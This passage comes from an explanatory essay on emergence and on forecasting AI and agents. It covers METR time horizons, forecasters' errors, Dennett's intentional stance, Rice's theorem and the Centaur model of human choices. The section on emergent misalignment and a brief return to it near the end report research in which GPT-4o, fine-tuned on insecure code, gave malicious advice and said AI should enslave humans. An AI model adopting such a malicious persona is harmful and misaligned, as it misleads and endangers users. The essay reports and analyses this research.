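This is a sensible use of the word "emergence", and it is close to Crutchfield's functional sense, since the network has to use the pattern. But emergence in this sense has little bearing on whether an ability can be predicted. Everyone could correctly predict the size at which a network forms an internal representation of the board, while another network could surprise its developers just by memorising a few more answers.

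### Emergent misalignment

Short, narrow training can also have unexpected effects. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for code with an answer that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code. In about a fifth of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code, it also gave malicious advice or made statements such as that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Berti and colleagues report that small amounts of contaminated data can have similarly broad effects.

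In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it to teach a security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So the code itself was not the cause. The misalignment seems to have come from the sort of character the examples implied, one who would slip flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

A few months later, researchers at OpenAI found evidence inside the model that fits this explanation. They split its internal activity into many features and compared them before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responded to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them.

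Like the checkerboard test on the density automata, this evidence shows what happens to the behaviour when someone changes the pattern. The model appears to use a macro variable that nobody wrote into it, so this is one of the better examples of intrinsic emergence in Crutchfield's sense.

The result was surprising because people had described the training data as "insecure code", which gave no reason to expect opinions about enslaving humans. The lack of a computational shortcut doesn't explain the surprise, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples is quick and anybody with access could have tried it earlier. The result is much less odd if the data is described as "what a malicious assistant would write". But researchers found this variable after they knew the result, and explaining a known case is easier than predicting a new one. A harder test would be to use the variable, before any training,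 to predict which innocent-looking datasets will have broad effects, and then train on them to check.

### Forecasting the whole field

Some forecasters ignore individual networks and extrapolate the progress of the best models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this with the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. In effect, METR fits a curve of the form

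$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

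The trend is remarkably regular, but it has been hard to extrapolate even one year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so her forecast may still have been too low for the old set. The old set also had few tasks long enough to test the newest models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours.

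Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is not always equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's plot doesn't quite mean steady progress.

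The kind of task also limits what can be predicted. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in its update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

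Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a lag of about a year and a half. But Naam says the gap is widening, which would mean that horizons on real work are growing more slowly, as well as lagging.

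His conclusion seems to contradict *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it too, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, was also a little too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress had been 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to 75%.

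| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters, 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
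| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 | September 2026, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow |

Todd and Naam are mostly talking about different things. Benchmark scores and revenue exceeded the forecasts, while results on the messier work inside companies were worse than one might have expected from the benchmark scores. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy so far.

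He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a model's odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals, five doublings take its score from 2% to about 40%, and five more take it to 95%. A forecast that extends a straight line from 2% through 4% will be far too low, for much the same reason as one that extrapolates from whole answers instead of tokens.

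Nearly all the misses in the table depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so they are not independent evidence that people are bad at forecasting AI. The trend did continue, so nearly everyone who had hedged made forecasts that were too low. If it had stopped in 2025, the same forecasts would have looked too high.

### Where the surprises came from

| Case | Derivable from a complete model? | Shortcut? | Used by the system? | Main reason for the surprise |
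|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in whole answers on arithmetic | Yes | Yes, through accuracy per token | No, the score exists only for the testers | Poor macro variable, too few test questions |
| Share of seeds that learn long addition | Yes | Yes, roughly, by extrapolation | No | Too little data, one run per size |
| Whether one particular seed succeeds | Yes | None known | Yes, a successful network uses its method | Missing shortcut |
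| Word in Context at 540 billion parameters | Yes | None known at the time | Unknown | Missing shortcut |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Perhaps, through the persona feature | Yes | Poor macro variable |
| Speed of progress since 2024 | Only if the model includes the industry | Rough trends | Yes, by companies and investors | Too little data on the new trend, and a misleading scale |

An ability may be predictable even if no known method predicts it. Nobody has proved that predicting the result of a training run is hard in the way that predicting a three-dimensional sandpile is, and a better measure might have shown progress on the Word in Context benchmark in smaller models.

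The last row differs from the others because the forecasters are part of the system they forecast. Companies use scaling laws to decide how much to spend on the next model, and investors study plots like METR's, so the trend depends partly on how many people believe in it. In this way it resembles the price in Crutchfield's market.

None of the cases in the table requires irreducible emergence to explain it. The first five involve neural networks run on digital computers, and repeating the training with the same data and seed would reproduce all of their surprises, including the misaligned answers. The sixth is harder to judge, because nobody could build a complete model of the industry, which would have to include its researchers and their ideas. But the forecasters' errors are not evidence of irreducible novelty either. Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and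 that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

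## How can an agent be predicted when its moves cannot?

AI forecasters mostly extrapolate measurements, but people predict one another by asking what someone wants and believes, and then what it would make sense for them to do. We can predict that a man who sees a brick flying at him will duck without tracing the light from the brick to his eyes or the signals from his eyes to his muscles.

### A chess player made of cells

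The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether the beliefs and desires it relies on are real. He begins with a simpler case, in which he had a computer print 900 dots that formed five black bars, then change some of them at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots have changed, a description such as "five black bars, except for dots 57 and 88" is much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows some description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

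Two people can find different real patterns in the same dots. One might use a simple pattern and accept frequent errors, while the other calculates more and makes fewer. Both can get rich betting on the next dot if they allow for their own error rates, so Dennett sees no need to call either wrong.

His main example is a computer built in the Game of Life and programmed to play chess against itself. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine with a universal computer inside would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. An observer could predict a machine of this sort at three levels:

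| What the observer follows | Work needed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Updating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps | Nothing |
| The computer's symbols and states | Running the chess program | Stray debris breaks the machine |
| Chess positions and good moves | Thinking about the position | Debris, or the program plays badly |

Someone who knew only the cells could predict all of them and still miss a regularity. Suppose we built a second machine from different parts and gave it a different but equally good program. The two would have little in common cell by cell, but any chess player would expect both to capture an undefended queen.

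Dennett describes the saving as compression, but it differs from the saving in the dots. The update rule and the starting cells already describe the machine's whole history exactly, so treating it as a chess player saves computation without shortening that description. A test that limits the observer's computing time, like the one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore suits this example better than Dennett's own test.

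Huneman contrasts Dennett's patterns with weakly emergent ones because Dennett's are redundant, which lets an observer work out the whole from a part. The chess machine has both kinds of pattern. There may be no shortcut for working out the exact state of its cells, but its moves follow a pattern that a person can use.

Philosophers disagree about why the intentional stance works. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett replies that selection can produce orderly behaviour without such structures, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. A forecaster can use the stance without settling this dispute.

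### Who will win

The intentional stance may reveal little about single moves in chess. Dennett estimates that it can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, which would leave three in a position with 30. If three remained at every turn, a game with 40 moves by each player could still go 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, different ways.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". A poor player can only guess the best move in each position, and would make the same guess for both grandmasters. Yudkowsky argues that, for the poor player, believing Kasparov is better means expecting him to win, whichever moves lead there.

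Chess ratings put a number on this expectation. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a 400-point advantage, this is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, and 800 points gives 0.99. A score of 0.91 isn't quite a 91% chance of winning, since 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games would also produce it.

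The forecast of who will win becomes more reliable as the match gets longer. If there were no draws and the games were independent, the stronger player in our 400-point example would win a ten-game match about 99.9% of the time, even though ten games have vastly more possible sequences of moves than one.

An outcome can be predicted without its path even when no agent is involved. In one comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader asks whether gravity is a genius too, since a ball rolls towards the lowest point. In another, a reader points out that the ball may get stuck on the way. This suggests a difference between the ball and an agent. A small ridge can stop the ball for good, but a strong chess player whose first plan fails will look for another. A forecast based on an agent's goal can therefore stay correct after changes that would make a forecast based on one particular route wrong.

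### General methods and particular cases

No program can do this for every possible agent by reading its code and working out what it will do. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program has it.

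For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever print the word "resign". For any program P, we can write a new one that runs P silently and then prints "resign". The new program prints the word only if P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether P stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. If a chess program can print only moves from a fixed list, and "resign" isn't on the list, it will never resign. Engineers can write programs to make such proofs easy, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Similarly, no method can determine for every program whether it will pursue a certain goal in all circumstances, but someone might prove that a particular program will.

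Rice's theorem also applies only to questions with no time limit, such as whether a program ever resigns. A checker can find out whether a program resigns within a million steps by running it for that long. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) asks whether a general method could be faster than running the program. He considers "deciders", programs that answer yes or no by a deadline, with silence counting as no.

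Suppose a predictor could always give a decider's answer before the deadline, with enough time left to reverse it. We could then build a contrary decider that, like the contrary program in Turing's proof, asks the predictor what it will decide and does the opposite. So the predictor can't exist, and any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. Lloyd applies this to introspection as well, concluding that a decider can't, in general, find out what it will decide any faster than by deciding.

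Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, use at least as much computation as we do. His proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that no general method is fast in every case. His own lunch orders are a counterexample. At Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order.

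### Does being unpredictable make an agent free?

Lloyd uses his result to explain why people feel free even if physics determines their decisions. He thinks a thermostat is too simple to have this feeling but a phone's operating system meets the criteria. Wolfram had earlier traced the apparent freedom of the will to computational irreducibility. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free.

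Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, accept that objection and look for something closer to actual freedom. They imagine John, a cook who makes a Canadian omelette one morning because he remembers his late wife. The night before, scientists scanned him and his apartment and locked a computer simulation of both in a safe. In the simulation, John also makes the omelette. Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife, not on whether it finishes before or after breakfast. If every successful simulation must reproduce those thoughts, they are in a sense the source of the decision wherever it occurs.

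They call this computational sourcehood and conjecture that it is common. In their version, every universal computer must run most other programs more or less step by step. They could not prove this, or even state it exactly in a satisfactory way. One obstacle is a universal computer they designed that goes through the steps but encrypts nearly all of the simulated program's memory, so no simple method can read the steps off.

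In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) makes the stronger claim that some questions about the future of every truly autonomous system are undecidable. On this account, an autonomous agent has internal states, generates some of its actions from them, and both senses and changes its surroundings. Azadi then chooses rules that make such an agent imitate a universal computer. This shows that an agent with these features can be universal, but not that every such agent is. For example, a thermostat with a timer has all three features, and its behaviour in a simple room is easy to predict.

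Azadi's definition of irreducibility also fails. It requires the Kolmogorov complexity of a process's result, given its input, to be about as large as the number of steps the process takes. But Rule 30 is a short program that can run for a very long time, so it doesn't meet the definition even if it has no shortcut.

There is a simpler reason to doubt that freedom depends on unpredictability. A coin toss is unpredictable, but nobody thinks the coin is free. Lloyd's choice of lunch doesn't seem any less free just because his wife could foresee it.

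### How well can a model predict people?

Lloyd's wife had watched him order for years. Psychologists have tried something similar on a large scale. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the transcripts from 90% of the participants, then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the rest.

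Each model's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Centaur scored 0.44 on new participants, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts the other scores the same way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
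| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because each of those models had to use one set of parameters for everybody, while psychologists normally fit the parameters separately for each person. The reasoning result is also less impressive than it looks. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five options, and if the experiment kept all five, assigning each option an equal probability would have scored 20%.

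Other researchers asked what Centaur's predictions depend on. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models, although it did best with the original instructions.

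Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data and tested this in more detail. When they hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received but left the choices in place, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain how well the models predict. But the training helped much less with unfamiliar experiments. All 14 models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new ones. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a familiar experiment, so that psychologists can see how much room their theories have to improve.

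Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a realistic series of choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swapped. People usually notice and switch within several rounds. A model that just repeats the last choice would predict nearly every round correctly, missing only the switch, but would never switch when playing by itself. When Centaur played by itself, some runs kept choosing the same machine after the swap. Llama without fine-tuning was worse at predicting choices but switched in a more human way.

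The two teams disagree about another slot-machine task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned and explored about as much as people. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't adjust to the number of rounds the way people do. They looked at how often it chose the better machine in each round, a more demanding comparison than total earnings.

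Some critics object to the whole approach. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it, and that Centaur lacks basic human limits. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) describes a memory test in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

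Binz and colleagues show how a model such as Centaur can help with explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another AI model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. A person can understand the new rule, and it fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

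### When goals mislead

Someone who assumed that players want money could have predicted the switch between slot machines without any data. The product experiment is harder to predict, because people who want the better product may still not know whom to follow when the most reliable expert disagrees with the majority. A forecaster also has to know what people believe, since a man who wants to avoid the brick won't duck if he hasn't seen it.

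We may not know an agent's goal. If someone has paid Kasparov to lose, predictions based on the ratings will be badly wrong. Afterwards we could say that he wanted to lose, but we can find a goal to fit any game once it is over. A goal helps us predict behaviour only if we can name it beforehand and it continues to fit new cases.

Goals can also be inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. From these preferences, we can predict their choice between any two of the drinks, but not among all three.

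Finally, the setting can change the goal. A grandmaster who plays to win at a tournament may try to keep the game going when teaching a child. A small amount of training can have a similar effect on an AI model. After training on examples of insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A long record of good behaviour before that training would have been a poor guide to how the model behaved afterwards.

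The table shows which prediction methods remain available for each kind of emergence. One system can belong in several rows, as a market of simulated traders may.

| Kind of emergence | Simulation | Coarse-graining | Statistics | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational, with a shortcut | Exact, but slower than the shortcut | Exact or approximate answers to some questions | Reliable frequencies if starting states follow a known pattern | Likely outcomes, if the system pursues a goal |
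| Weak | Exact, at the full cost of every step | Cheap answers to some questions, if someone finds a suitable macro description | Frequencies, such as how often large avalanches occur, but rarely the exact next event | Likely outcomes for a system like the chess machine, but nothing for Rule 30 |
| Intrinsic, functional sense | Exact, given a complete model | Often good, if it keeps the pattern the system uses | Good until the system changes, perhaps in response to the forecast | Likely outcomes, if the goals are known and stable |
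| Intrinsic, irreducible sense (no established case) | Fails once something new appears | Works only for what the novelty leaves unchanged | Frequencies, if new things appear at a steady rate | Perhaps the outcome, if the new thing serves an old goal |
| Strong (no established case) | Fails where the new causal powers act, unless the model includes their laws | Works if observation has revealed regular macro laws | Frequencies, while conditions stay the same | Likely outcomes, if the new powers serve stable goals |
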